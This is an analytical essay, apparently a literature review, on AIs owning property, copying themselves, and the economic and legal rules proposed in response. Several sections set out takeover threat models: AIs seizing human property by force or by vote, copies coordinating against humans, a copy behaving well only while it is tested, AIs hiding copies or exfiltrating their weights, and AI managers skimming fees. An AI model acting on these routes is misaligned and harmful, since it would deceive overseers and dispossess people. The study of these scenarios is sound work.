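
Scarcity of this kind seems far away at present, but how soon humans would feel the competition depends mainly on how quickly AIs can build power stations and hardware. The Earth receives about 9,000 times as much energy from the sun as people use. If AIs used as much energy as humanity does today and their use doubled every year, they would need all of that sunlight after about 13 years. If their use grew 3% a year, it would take about 300 years.

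Humans who own the land they live on, and enough land and energy to supply themselves, don't need to worry about these prices. They can eat what they grow or sell some of it at the higher price. They are at risk if they sell the land. A family might reasonably accept 50 million dollars for its farm, but if it spends the money, it will have to buy food in an economy where AIs bid for farmland. If it buys shares instead, it is safe only as long as their value keeps up with the price of food.

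Governments could also tax rents and share the revenue. Korinek notes that a tax on a fixed resource doesn't discourage production, since nobody can respond by making less land. The rent that makes life expensive for people without land could then pay for what they need, if governments still wanted to collect and distribute it.

### Owning without controlling

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans could still legally own their property but lose control of it. It suggests that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs took over these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve humans, even if no AI tried to seize power.

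The paper distinguishes between relative economic loss, which is a loss of share, and absolute loss, which is a loss of consumption. At first, humans might become richer than ever while steering a shrinking part of what the economy does. Later, AIs might outcompete them for basic resources, and people might struggle to meet their needs.

The argument is that investors who make their own decisions will earn less than those who delegate them to an AI, so most owners will delegate. Over time, they may become unable to tell whether the AI is managing their money well. Korinek sees an early version of this in large technology companies, which accumulate wealth while their shareholders have very limited control.

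An AI manager could use this position to collect the agency rents in Korinek's model. Suppose AI managers kept two percentage points of the yearly return on human wealth as fees. Suppose also that they spent only 0.1% of their own wealth a year, like the other AI owners, while humans still spent 2%. The fees would slow the growth of human wealth and add to AI wealth, so the human share of all capital would fall from 99% to half in about 27 years instead of 242, without anyone taking humans' property. Competition among managers could reduce the fees, but only if owners could compare the managers' results or hire another AI they trusted to compare them.

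Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies even if AIs own nothing. A government that earned most of its revenue from taxes on automated companies would need its citizens' work less, whoever owned those companies. AI ownership would further weaken people's influence, because wealthy AIs could pay for political influence and companies could sell to AIs instead of people.

The argument is still theoretical, and having little control doesn't always make an owner poor. A retired teacher with an index fund has no real say over the thousands of companies in it but usually does well, because the law entitles every share to the same dividend. Courts and legislatures provide that protection, and they still answer largely to people like the teacher. Human owners could tolerate little influence over companies for a long time, but losing influence over the laws that define their shares would be much more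 dangerous.

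## Whether human property would be respected

AIs strong enough to take human property might still leave it alone because they fear that other AIs would rob them next, or because they expect to earn more from long-term trade with humans. Copying weakens both reasons, because copies may trust one another not to steal and can do work that AIs would otherwise buy from humans. If copies could vote, they might not need force to take human property. The evidence for these claims is mostly game theory and historical analogy.

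### Who would be next?

Most societies contain groups that could take over by force if their members acted together, but such revolts are rare. Hanson gives the example of short people killing all the tall people. Short people know that blond people might be the next victims, and many of them have tall friends. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighboring countries, or slaves and free people. Hanson therefore advises letting emulations live and work among ordinary people and use the same banks and markets. Banishing them to space or treating them as property would make a revolt more likely, and Hanson thinks the same is true of any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

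Assadi develops the fear of being next into a general theory. Secure property is a focal point, an arrangement that each person follows because they expect everyone else to, like driving on the right. Assadi's example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it all, and they would easily win a civil war. Some Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks nobody tries mainly because every other owner would wonder who was next, and people would stop investing.

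Americans outside Alaska own roughly 180 trillion dollars, so if their property lost about 0.6% of its value, that would cancel their gain from robbing Alaska. The same arithmetic applies to AIs. If humans owned 20% of all wealth, AIs could profit from taking it as long as the seizure destroyed less than 20% of all wealth. If humans owned 1%, destroying just over 1% of all wealth would make the seizure unprofitable. By this argument, human property is in most danger while humans still own a large share of wealth.

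Bostrom and Shulman likewise suggest that AIs could leave humans a little while giving up almost nothing. They compare giving humans everything, nothing, or 0.01% of all resources. In an economy 10,000 times the size of today's, 0.01% would equal today's entire economy.

Under Assadi's theory, people who no longer work would keep their property, because AIs would respect a retired teacher's shares to keep their own shares safe. The main historical evidence is the collapse of the Russian economy between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. Lenin soon retreated from these policies. This is good evidence against abolishing everyone's property, but weaker evidence against robbing one group.

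### A game of attack and trade

Salib and Goldstein give a different reason for peace, using a game between two players, humans and AIs. Under present law, a company can delete or retrain an AI whose goals it dislikes. The game counts this as an attack by humans. An attack by AIs is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. The points stand for how well each side does:

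| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans leave AIs alone, the AIs get 5,000 points by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same holds for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 points each, although each would get 3,000 if both kept the peace.

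A peace treaty would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A right not to be deleted might persuade AIs to submit, but only if it left them more than the 1,000 points they expect from fighting. Humans would also have to keep more than the 3,000 points they get from leaving AIs alone. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 points instead of 5,000, no division of the points could satisfy both sides.

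Salib and Goldstein's solution is to let AIs make ordinary contracts and keep what they earn. In a sale without courts, a party that cheats an honest partner gets 5 points and the partner gets nothing. If both are honest, they get 3 each, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but a court can solve it by making the cheater pay damages. Cheating an honest partner then earns 2 points, less than the 3 earned by being honest.

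In the full game, each side chooses every round between trading, which earns 3 points, and attacking, which earns 5,000 points and ends the game. Trading for 1,667 rounds earns 5,001 points, so a side that expects the other to keep trading that long does better by trading than by attacking.

This result depends on how much the players care about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. But if each round counts for over 0.06% less than the one before, even endless trade is worth less than 5,000 points. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the two sides would need to trade about 84 times a year to reach that value. At 0.1% a year, two trades a year would be enough, so a patient AI has more reason to keep the peace. But if the AI could invest what it seized, patience would also make attacking more attractive.

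A more serious problem is that the game gives an attacker 5,000 points in total, as if it lost everything it had earned from trade. Salib and Goldstein's appendix has a three-round version in which trading earns 4 points a round, or 12 in total, and attacking earns 10. A real attacker would keep its earlier profits, so it could trade for two rounds, attack in the third and finish with 18 points. Only the prospect of future trade can restrain it, so peace is secure only while AIs expect humans to have something worth buying for a long time. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if humans run out of things to offer.

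Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side has to trust the other. If future trade is worth 5,100 points, an AI should keep the peace only if it is at least 91% sure that humans will too. If trade is worth 10,000 points, 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant property rights before AIs become dangerous. By doing so, humans would give up profits they could have kept, making their peaceful intentions more believable.

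They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is especially relevant to AI owners because it concerned investment rather than work. But none of these people could replace their trading partners with copies of themselves.

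### What copying does to the game

Salib and Goldstein note that copies with identical goals would in effect be a single decision-maker if they could coordinate. They already treat all AIs as one player, so cooperation among copies does not undermine their model, but copying also changes the payoffs.

An AI's ability to copy itself makes trade with humans less valuable to it, because cheap copies would erode humans' comparative advantage. If each trade were worth 0.3 points instead of 3, the AI would need 16,667 rounds of trade to earn as much as it would from an attack.

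Copying also makes conquest less wasteful. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the resources from fighting, so both gain from a settlement that divides the 20% a war would destroy. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker who hacks a digital population can take over its hardware undamaged. A conqueror that can copy itself could immediately run copies on that hardware. If such a war destroyed only 1% of resources, each side could expect 49.5% from fighting and would gain little from a settlement.

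A lineage that makes many copies may also become more likely to win a war. Suppose its chance of winning rises to 90% and war would still destroy a fifth of all resources. The lineage can then expect 72% of all resources from fighting, and humans can expect 8%. Peace is still possible, but the lineage will insist on at least 72%. If humans owned half of everything at the start, they would have to give up almost half of their property to avoid a war. The game may explain why AIs would not attack, but it does not show that they would respect existing property.

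Humans who expected this would have a reason to attack first, while they were still stronger. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to own property but would deny them a right to copy themselves without oversight, partly because many copies could coordinate in ways that remove the incentives for peace.

### Would copies fear each other?

Hanson's and Assadi's argument holds only if there are many separate owners who distrust one another. An AI with $10 million might be able to gain another million by helping to rob humans. It should refuse if the robbery would give it more than a 9% chance of later being robbed of everything itself. Among 1,000 unrelated AIs, the risk might easily be that high. But if the AI's own lineage holds 95% of all AI wealth and its members trust one another, only the owners of the other 5% are a threat.

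In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argues that evolution would favor groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He extends the argument to other copyable software in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, where he compares such groups to social insects. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson summarizes the reasoning as follows: coordination can bring huge gains, shared values make it easier, and giving copies shared values is easy. Bostrom and Shulman add that members of such a group would not be deterred by threats of personal punishment. Shulman also thinks these groups could help solve global coordination problems, so they might either protect or break a peace.

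Assadi considers three arrangements that AIs might prefer to the present system of property. In one, a single superintelligence owns everything. This could happen if AI systems improved their own software so quickly that one became far more capable than everyone else. Assadi puts the chance of such rapid self-improvement at 5 to 10%, because the supply of chips would be fixed in the meantime and the AIs would have to produce all their own data. A lineage could also become the only important owner by growing in number, without being smarter than its rivals. That would take longer because the lineage would have to buy chips, land and power from others, giving them time to respond.

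When AIs can copy themselves, the most worrying arrangement is one in which only AIs with superhuman skill at coordination own property. Assadi argues that even rational AIs would struggle to coordinate, because they have private information and cannot always bind themselves to keep a promise. They could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement, but one side might hide a flaw in it. Two new copies can coordinate much more easily, because each knows what the other can do and how it thinks. But if each wants wealth for itself, each may correctly predict that the other will cheat.

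Assadi also observes that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though it is far better organized than he is. But a government stronger than Amazon protects the ice cream seller, and a lineage that made up most of the economy might have no such authority above it.

In the remaining arrangement, all AIs own property and humans own none. Assadi asks why AIs would unite against humans instead of forming mixed alliances. Copying makes mixed alliances more plausible, since a copy might be loyal to its lineage and see rival lineages as a bigger threat than humans. Denying AIs rights could unite them anyway by giving them a shared grievance. Assadi compares this to slave revolts, including the one in Haiti, whose leader ordered the killing of the French there in 1804.

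### Why copies might not act as one

Copies of the same AI develop different knowledge and interests over time. After ten years, one copy may lease farmland from humans while another owns ships, and a seizure of human property that enriches the second might ruin the first. Hanson expects some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly.

A large plot is also hard to keep secret, because any copy that knows of it might reveal it. But new copies think alike, so if one would keep the secret, the others probably would too.

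That similarity could also help humans. Bostrom and Shulman note that identical copies provide a lot of data for predicting how each of them will behave. A government could give one copy a staged opportunity to join a robbery and learn something about all the others. The test would fail if the copy realized it was being tested and behaved well until the test was over.

New copies that share a goal and a bank account are therefore the most likely to act together, while copies that have lived apart for years and own separate fortunes are more like the distrustful owners in Assadi's argument.

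### Property that is secure only for some

The strong can also change property rules to exclude the weak while still respecting one another's property. For example, until 1865, American law treated enslaved people as property, while white owners traded and invested with confidence.

Assadi replies that such lines tend to move. The German pastor Martin Niemöller at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews, but became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish descent. But in America, slavery lasted about two centuries without spreading to white owners. Such a line protects the strong most reliably when none of them can become part of the group it excludes, and no AI could become a human.

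The Cherokee lost their land even though they had done much of what Hanson recommends. They farmed, traded with their neighbors, adopted a written constitution and signed treaties with the United States. In 1832 Georgia distributed their land to white settlers by lottery. The Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the federal government still forced about 16,000 people to move west, and thousands died.

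Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from the Americans' point of view. Jefferson had encouraged tribes to take up modern farming, which needed less land, and expected them to give up the rest peacefully. Jackson abandoned that policy because of racist ideology and because there were too few police to keep settlers out. Other tribes then had less reason to trust American promises, which made later wars worse.

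This may be right, but taxpayers, soldiers and later settlers bore most of those costs, while the lottery winners got the land. A seizure can harm the stronger side as a whole and still happen if the people who carry it out gain from it.

Assadi's most plausible example of total expropriation that served the conquerors' interests is Tasmania, where Europeans met people with very simple technology and no authorities to negotiate with. In India, by contrast, the British let some royal houses keep their lands until 1948. Assadi concludes that AIs are most likely to expropriate humans if a separate and much stronger AI society appears suddenly, and less likely if many kinds of AI join the economy gradually. Copying makes the sudden case more likely, because one kind of AI could grow from a few instances to millions as fast as factories could build the hardware.

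### Upheavals at digital speed

Human owners would also have to keep their property through conflicts among AIs. Bostrom and Shulman think digital minds could run at least thousands of times as fast as humans. They warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happened as often in digital time as they have in human history, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime.

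If human societies have one major upheaval every 100 years, a society running 1,000 times as fast would have one about every five weeks, or 800 in an 80-year human life. Even with a 99% chance of keeping their property through each upheaval, people would have about a 0.03% chance of keeping it through all 800. At ten times human speed, there would be eight upheavals, and the chance would be 92%.

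Nobody knows whether upheavals would speed up this much. New weapons and shifts in wealth might come faster, but harvests and shipping would not. AI owners that expected to live for centuries would also have a strong reason to prevent upheavals. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs could enforce constitutions, and that exact copying could keep the enforcers committed to minority rights. They add that the same method could preserve a tyranny.

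### Taking property by vote

Copies that could vote might take human property legally, by outvoting humans. Bostrom and Shulman point out that one person, one vote is no safeguard once someone can mass-produce voters. In a country with 100 million human voters, one million AI voters who doubled their number every month would outnumber them after seven months.

They could begin with a tax that treats everyone alike. For example, 100 million humans might own 90% of a country's wealth and 900 million copies the other 10%. A new law could then tax all wealth at 10% a year and pay everyone an equal share of the money. If everyone earns the same return and saves the same share of their income, humans' share of the wealth falls to 82% after one year and 38% after ten. Humans who own little would gain, and rich AIs with few copies would lose, so humans and AIs might not vote as opposing blocs.

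A majority could also change property law in ways that mainly hurt humans. For instance, it could let power companies buy any land at the price recorded a year earlier. If humans owned most of the land and its price doubled every year, they would receive half of what their land was worth.

Owners' fear that their own property will be taken next offers little protection against taxes and compulsory purchase. Owners are used to both, and a lineage of AI copies that votes for a tax may expect to keep its majority. A constitution can slow the process. The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes property for public use, but it leaves much more room for taxes, and a large enough majority can amend it.

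AIs could own property without voting. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and non-citizen immigrants already do, and that few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. Salib and Goldstein make no firm recommendation on whether AIs should vote. If only humans could vote, human property would be much safer from this kind of law, but AI owners would have to trust humans not to use the same powers against them.

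## Rules proposed for owners that can copy themselves

Proposed rules for owners that can copy themselves limit how many copies they make, how much wealth they keep, or what they may own. Most of these rules solve one problem but not the others. Nobody has tried any of them on an AI, so the evidence comes from economic models, arithmetic and similar rules for people and companies.

### Limits on copying

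Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a parent might have to post a bond large enough to meet its offspring's needs before creating them. A copy that found no work would then live on its parent's money instead of a public basic income.

A bond would also slow the fall in wages. In the earlier example, a copy needs 20,000 dollars of hardware and 10,000 a year in upkeep, and breaks even at a wage of 12,000. Suppose the law requires a bond of 50,000 dollars, enough for five years of upkeep, held in safe assets that pay 5% instead of the usual 10%. The parent then gives up 2,500 dollars a year, so copying stops once the wage falls to 14,500 dollars. A bond large enough to cover the copy's upkeep forever would be 200,000 dollars, and copying would stop at a wage of 22,000.

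Rich lineages could post many bonds, while poor ones would need a lender. An owner could avoid the bond by starting the copy in another country, or use one bond for two copies if officials could not tell them apart.

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a quota, under which an owner would need a permit for each copy. In the contract-law market, where customers spend 50 million dollars a year, a limit of 1,670 lawyers keeps the wage close to 30,000 dollars, so each permit is worth almost 18,000 dollars a year to its holder. A government that gave all the permits to one lineage would be giving it 30 million dollars a year. The government could instead auction the permits or give them to human citizens to rent out.

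An owner could legally get around a quota by buying faster hardware, since one AI lawyer running ten times as fast can do the work of ten. To prevent this, the quota would have to limit computing power, and officials would have to check privately owned computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest an AI inspector that reports whether it found a crime and then erases its memory of the inspection.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an AI might have to share its vote with its copies. One million AI voters could then double in number every month and still have only one million votes. An owner could try to avoid this by creating slightly different minds and calling them new individuals, so the rule would have to cover every mind an owner creates. The rule would also give a copy that had lived its own life for fifty years less than a hundredth of a vote. Bostrom and Shulman also mention a narrower rule,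 which would reduce the political power only of illegally mass-produced copies.

### Would people accept these rules for themselves?

Shulman and Bostrom test such rules by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same abilities. They imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Some people would have far more children than they could support, and the welfare system would soon go bankrupt. They think societies would respond by limiting reproduction. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, societies would probably change the voting rules too.

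The main objection to such limits is that they would violate reproductive liberty if applied to humans today. If digital minds have the same moral status as humans, rules that favor humans might also resemble doctrines of racial supremacy, a comparison that Shulman and Bostrom take seriously.

The test answers the objection about liberty well. A limit on copying would apply to anyone who could copy themselves, including an emulated human, and officials could enforce it without touching anyone's body. China's one-child policy, by contrast, led to forced abortions and sterilizations. But once an illegal copy is running, deleting it might be killing someone. The law could fine the parent and let the copy live, although a rich parent might willingly pay the fine.

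The test gives less support to rules that favor humans just for being human. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They add that many digital minds would differ from humans in ways that could justify different treatment.

### Taxing copies

If politicians feel forced to act, Hanson advises them to tax emulations and their copies instead of banning them, and to give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than under a ban.

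Suppose the government taxes each copy working as a contract lawyer 8,000 dollars a year. The break-even wage rises from 12,000 dollars to 20,000, the number of lawyers falls from about 4,170 to 2,500, and the tax raises 20 million dollars a year. Customers bear the cost in the long run, because their 50 million dollars buys less legal work. Human lawyers who leave the trade when the wage is below 30,000 dollars would still leave. Keeping them would take a tax of at least 18,000 dollars per copy.

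Hanson notes that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. A copy might earn just enough to keep running, while the tax money went to a former lawyer with a million dollars in shares. If the tax were introduced suddenly, about 1,400 of the 4,170 copies could no longer pay for their energy and would have to shut down before the wage rose enough to support the rest.

A tax per copy has almost no effect on a single patient owner. An AI with 1 billion dollars and no copies would pay 8,000 dollars a year while earning 100 million on its investments. Owners with many copies could hide some, move them abroad or run fewer copies at higher speeds. A tax on computing power would account for speed but would also discourage useful investment in hardware.

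### Taxing wealth

Trammell and Patel argue that if machines do all the work, a global and highly progressive tax on capital will be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. In the earlier example, humans spend 2% of their wealth a year and AI owners spend 0.1%. If everyone's wealth were taxed at 1% a year and the revenue went to humans who saved it, the human share of all capital would not fall below about 53%. A tax of 1.9% would stop the AI owners' share from growing at all. If humans spent the payments instead, they would live better for a while, but AI owners would still own half of all capital after 242 years, as they would without the tax.

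A wealth tax would do almost nothing about falling wages. A copy with no savings would owe nothing, and a 1% tax on its hardware would raise the break-even wage only from $12,000 to $12,200.

Albrecht argues that a capital tax would even lower human wages. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will build fewer machines until the return before tax rises enough to provide it. Workers with fewer machines produce less and earn less. An agreement among all countries would not prevent this, because savers could still avoid the tax by spending their money. The objection is convincing while people earn much of their income from work, but it matters less once wages are a tiny part of income. It would not apply to owners that save the same fraction of their wealth whatever the return.

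Capital can also move to countries with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel explain that an investor can move capital without shipping machines abroad, by building the next ones elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. If one raises its tax and all new investment goes to the other, then at a 5% return the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after a little over eight years. At a 50% return, this takes one year. Factories that need no workers could be built almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

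Governments can sometimes force tax havens to cooperate. Trammell and Patel give the example of a 2010 American law that threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the United States unless they reported their American customers. The threat led Switzerland to give up much of its banking secrecy because Swiss banks needed access to the American economy. But a haven that attracted most of the world's robots might grow too large for such threats to work.

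An AI could also avoid a progressive tax by copying itself. If the tax is 2% of wealth above 10 million dollars, an AI with 1 billion owes 19.8 million a year. If it divides the money among 100 copies, each has 10 million and owes nothing. The tax would need a rule that adds up the wealth of the whole lineage, like the British rule for associated companies.

Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring owners to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth, as American law already requires of foundations. This would directly limit how much patient owners can save, but an AI could pay its own copies for advice and count the payments as spending.

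### Taxing spending first and AI capital later

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend different taxes for two stages. In the first stage, AI replaces most human labor but humans still do most of the consuming. Wage taxes then raise little money, so the main tax should be on consumption. They estimate that a 37.5% consumption tax could replace all current American taxes. A constant rate doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later.

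*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also finds that a consumption tax would reduce income inequality if the government paid the proceeds to everyone as a basic income. It would increase inequality if the government spent the proceeds on capital investment or AI subsidies.

A consumption tax collects little from a patient owner. A human with $1 million who buys goods worth $20,000 a year pays $7,500 in tax. An AI with the same wealth that spends $1,000 pays $375, and its fortune grows faster than the human's. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax is efficient, but point out that it would still let ownership of capital become completely concentrated.

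In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems use a growing share of resources for their own purposes, and a tax on human consumption can't reach that share. They model an extreme case in which one AI owns all capital. Each year it spends part of its resources on its own goals, and the government taxes what is left and gives the money to humans. They compare this tax to harvesting a growing tree, which stops growing if humans take too much.

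Suppose the AI has 100 trillion dollars of capital, which grows to 110 trillion in a year after the AI's own spending. A 4% tax gives humans 4.4 trillion dollars and leaves 105.6 trillion to grow. A tax of about 9.1% gives them 10 trillion but returns the capital to 100 trillion each year, so it never grows. Human income under the lower tax starts at less than half of what the higher tax provides, but exceeds it after about 15 years.

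In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the human discount rate, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4%, and does not depend on how patient the AI is. If people are less willing to wait for future gains and capital grows by 20% a year, the best rate rises to about 11%. The model assumes that humans can still tax an AI that owns everything, but taxing it may be harder than choosing the rate. Korinek and Lockwood suggest corporate income taxes as a starting point, since these already apply to legal persons that aren't human. But these taxes would have to change, because they now largely exempt the ordinary return on investment.

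### Limits on what AIs may own

The strictest option is to let AIs own nothing. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) discusses people who might want an AI to manage or inherit their wealth, and suggests that letting the AI handle limited expenses may be the most the law can reasonably offer for now. It also warns that managing someone's property can quickly turn into owning it in practice.

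Arbel and colleagues propose AI-run companies with human shareholders. A patient AI could then build up a fortune only if the shareholders allowed it. Copies working for these companies would still push wages down. An AI could also pay someone $1,000 a year to register as the owner and never collect a dividend. Arbel and colleagues propose penalizing businesses that fail to check an AI's registration, but this registration would look valid.

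A compromise would let AIs keep their wages and buy many kinds of property, but not land or controlling stakes in companies. Humans would still receive the rent on land, which could support them if AIs made land scarce. At first, this would reserve only a small part of total income for humans. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of income comes from natural resources today, but they expect that share to eventually approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

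California once applied a similar rule to people. A 1913 law let Japanese immigrants work on farms but not own farmland, until the state's highest court struck it down in 1952 because it discriminated by race. While it was in force, many families put land in the names of their American-born children, and others farmed on short leases. An AI could likewise put land in a human's name. Ordinary leases to AIs would undermine the rule less, since a human would still collect the rent, but a 999-year lease with all the rent paid in advance would amount to a sale.

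A limit on controlling stakes would also have to apply to each lineage as a whole. If each AI could own up to 10% of a company, ten copies with 6% each could still own 60% together.

### A stake for every human

Governments could also give humans property before AIs start to compete for it. Korinek and Lockwood discuss public investment funds, universal basic capital (shares in AI companies for everyone) and windfall clauses, in which a company promises to share any exceptionally large profits. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for equity taxes that would give the public part ownership of AI companies. These measures work as insurance, because the shares would become valuable in a future where people lose their wages.

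Bostrom and Shulman suggest three possible minimums for humans:

- Everyone has access to at least a fantastically good life.
- Everyone has at least one quadrillionth of all resources in the accessible universe.
- Humanity controls a significant fraction of all natural resources and wealth, such as 10%, spread widely among people.

They consider the case for each minimum plausible, but weaker for each one further down the list. Giving 8 billion people one quadrillionth of the total each would take only 0.0008% of it. But if the accessible universe contains 10²¹ stars, each person would get a million.

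Shulman and Bostrom compare giving humans all resources, none, or 0.01%, with the rest going to the digital minds that benefit most. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, giving humans 0.01% is about 99.99% as good as giving them nothing. For ordinary humans, it might be more than 90% as good as having everything, because the economy would be so large. Both sides therefore have a reason to agree to the 0.01% share before they know which of them will be stronger.

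The 90% figure is a guess. The agreement would also have to last after AIs became stronger. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority of them want to uphold it. They also ask whether it is fair to design a mind to consent.

How long a human stake lasts depends on how fast people spend it. Suppose the world's wealth is 500 trillion dollars and returns 10% a year. A public fund holds 10% of it for 8 billion people, or 6,250 dollars each. AI owners hold the rest and spend 0.1% a year. If the fund also pays out 0.1% a year, it keeps its 10% share, and each person gets about 6 dollars in the first year and about 6,400 dollars a year after 70 years. If it pays out 2%, each person gets 125 dollars in the first year and about 34,000 dollars a year after 70 years, but the fund's share falls to 2.9% over that time. Annual payments at the 0.1% rate would not overtake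 those at the 2% rate until year 158.

People might also sell their stakes too cheaply. In 1992 Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers for very little, and a few investors gained control of valuable firms. When Congress settled Alaska Native land claims in 1971, it gave Alaska Natives shares in new companies and barred them from selling the shares for 20 years. It later extended the restriction unless shareholders voted to lift it. Human stakes in the AI economy would probably need similar limits on selling.

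### The case against restriction

Hanson also advises against especially heavy taxes on emulations, which, like segregation, might provoke a revolt. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post, predicts that AIs whose goals differ from ours will seek autonomy in any case. They might ask for legal rights, or smuggle out their own weights and run themselves on other computers. A yearly tax of 18,000 dollars per copy would give an AI a reason to hide copies, because each hidden copy would save it that amount. Hidden copies could not rely on the courts, so they would also have less reason to support the law.

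Restrictions may also make AIs less productive. Windfall Trust cites research finding that energy workers in East Germany's planned economy were less than half as productive as those in West Germany. This is weak evidence about the effects of a moderate tax on AIs, because East and West Germany differed in many other ways and an AI might work equally hard however much it is paid.

Hanson also argues that delaying the first emulations would increase inequality, because hardware would keep getting cheaper. At 20,000 dollars of hardware per copy, filling all 4,170 contract-law jobs would cost 83 million dollars. If the price halved every two years, a lineage that started after a ten-year delay could fill them for 2.6 million dollars. The first lineage to arrive could then much more easily take over the whole trade before any rival was ready.

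This is a good argument against delaying the technology, but it doesn't show that AIs should be able to own property as soon as they can copy themselves. Governments could delay ownership while they give humans stakes and set up a register of copies. The drawback of waiting is that the developers who own the first AIs would keep the early profits.

### Which rule addresses which problem

| Rule | Falling wages | A patient owner's growing share | Payments and votes per head | Likely way around it |
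|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond for each copy | Slows the fall | No | Payments only | Copying abroad |
| Quota on copies | Yes | No | Yes | Faster hardware |
| Votes shared with copies | No | No | Votes only | New minds that aren't exact copies |
| Tax per copy | Yes, if high enough | No | Partly | Hidden copies or faster hardware |
| Progressive wealth tax | No | Yes | No | Low-tax countries or splitting the fortune |
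| Consumption tax | No | Very little | No | Spending disguised as investment |
| Human shareholders only | No | Yes | Yes | Humans paid to pose as owners |
| No land or controlling stakes for AIs | No | Partly | No | Land in human names, or shares split among copies |
| Stakes for all humans | No, but replaces lost income | Only if people spend slowly | No | Buying people's stakes cheaply |
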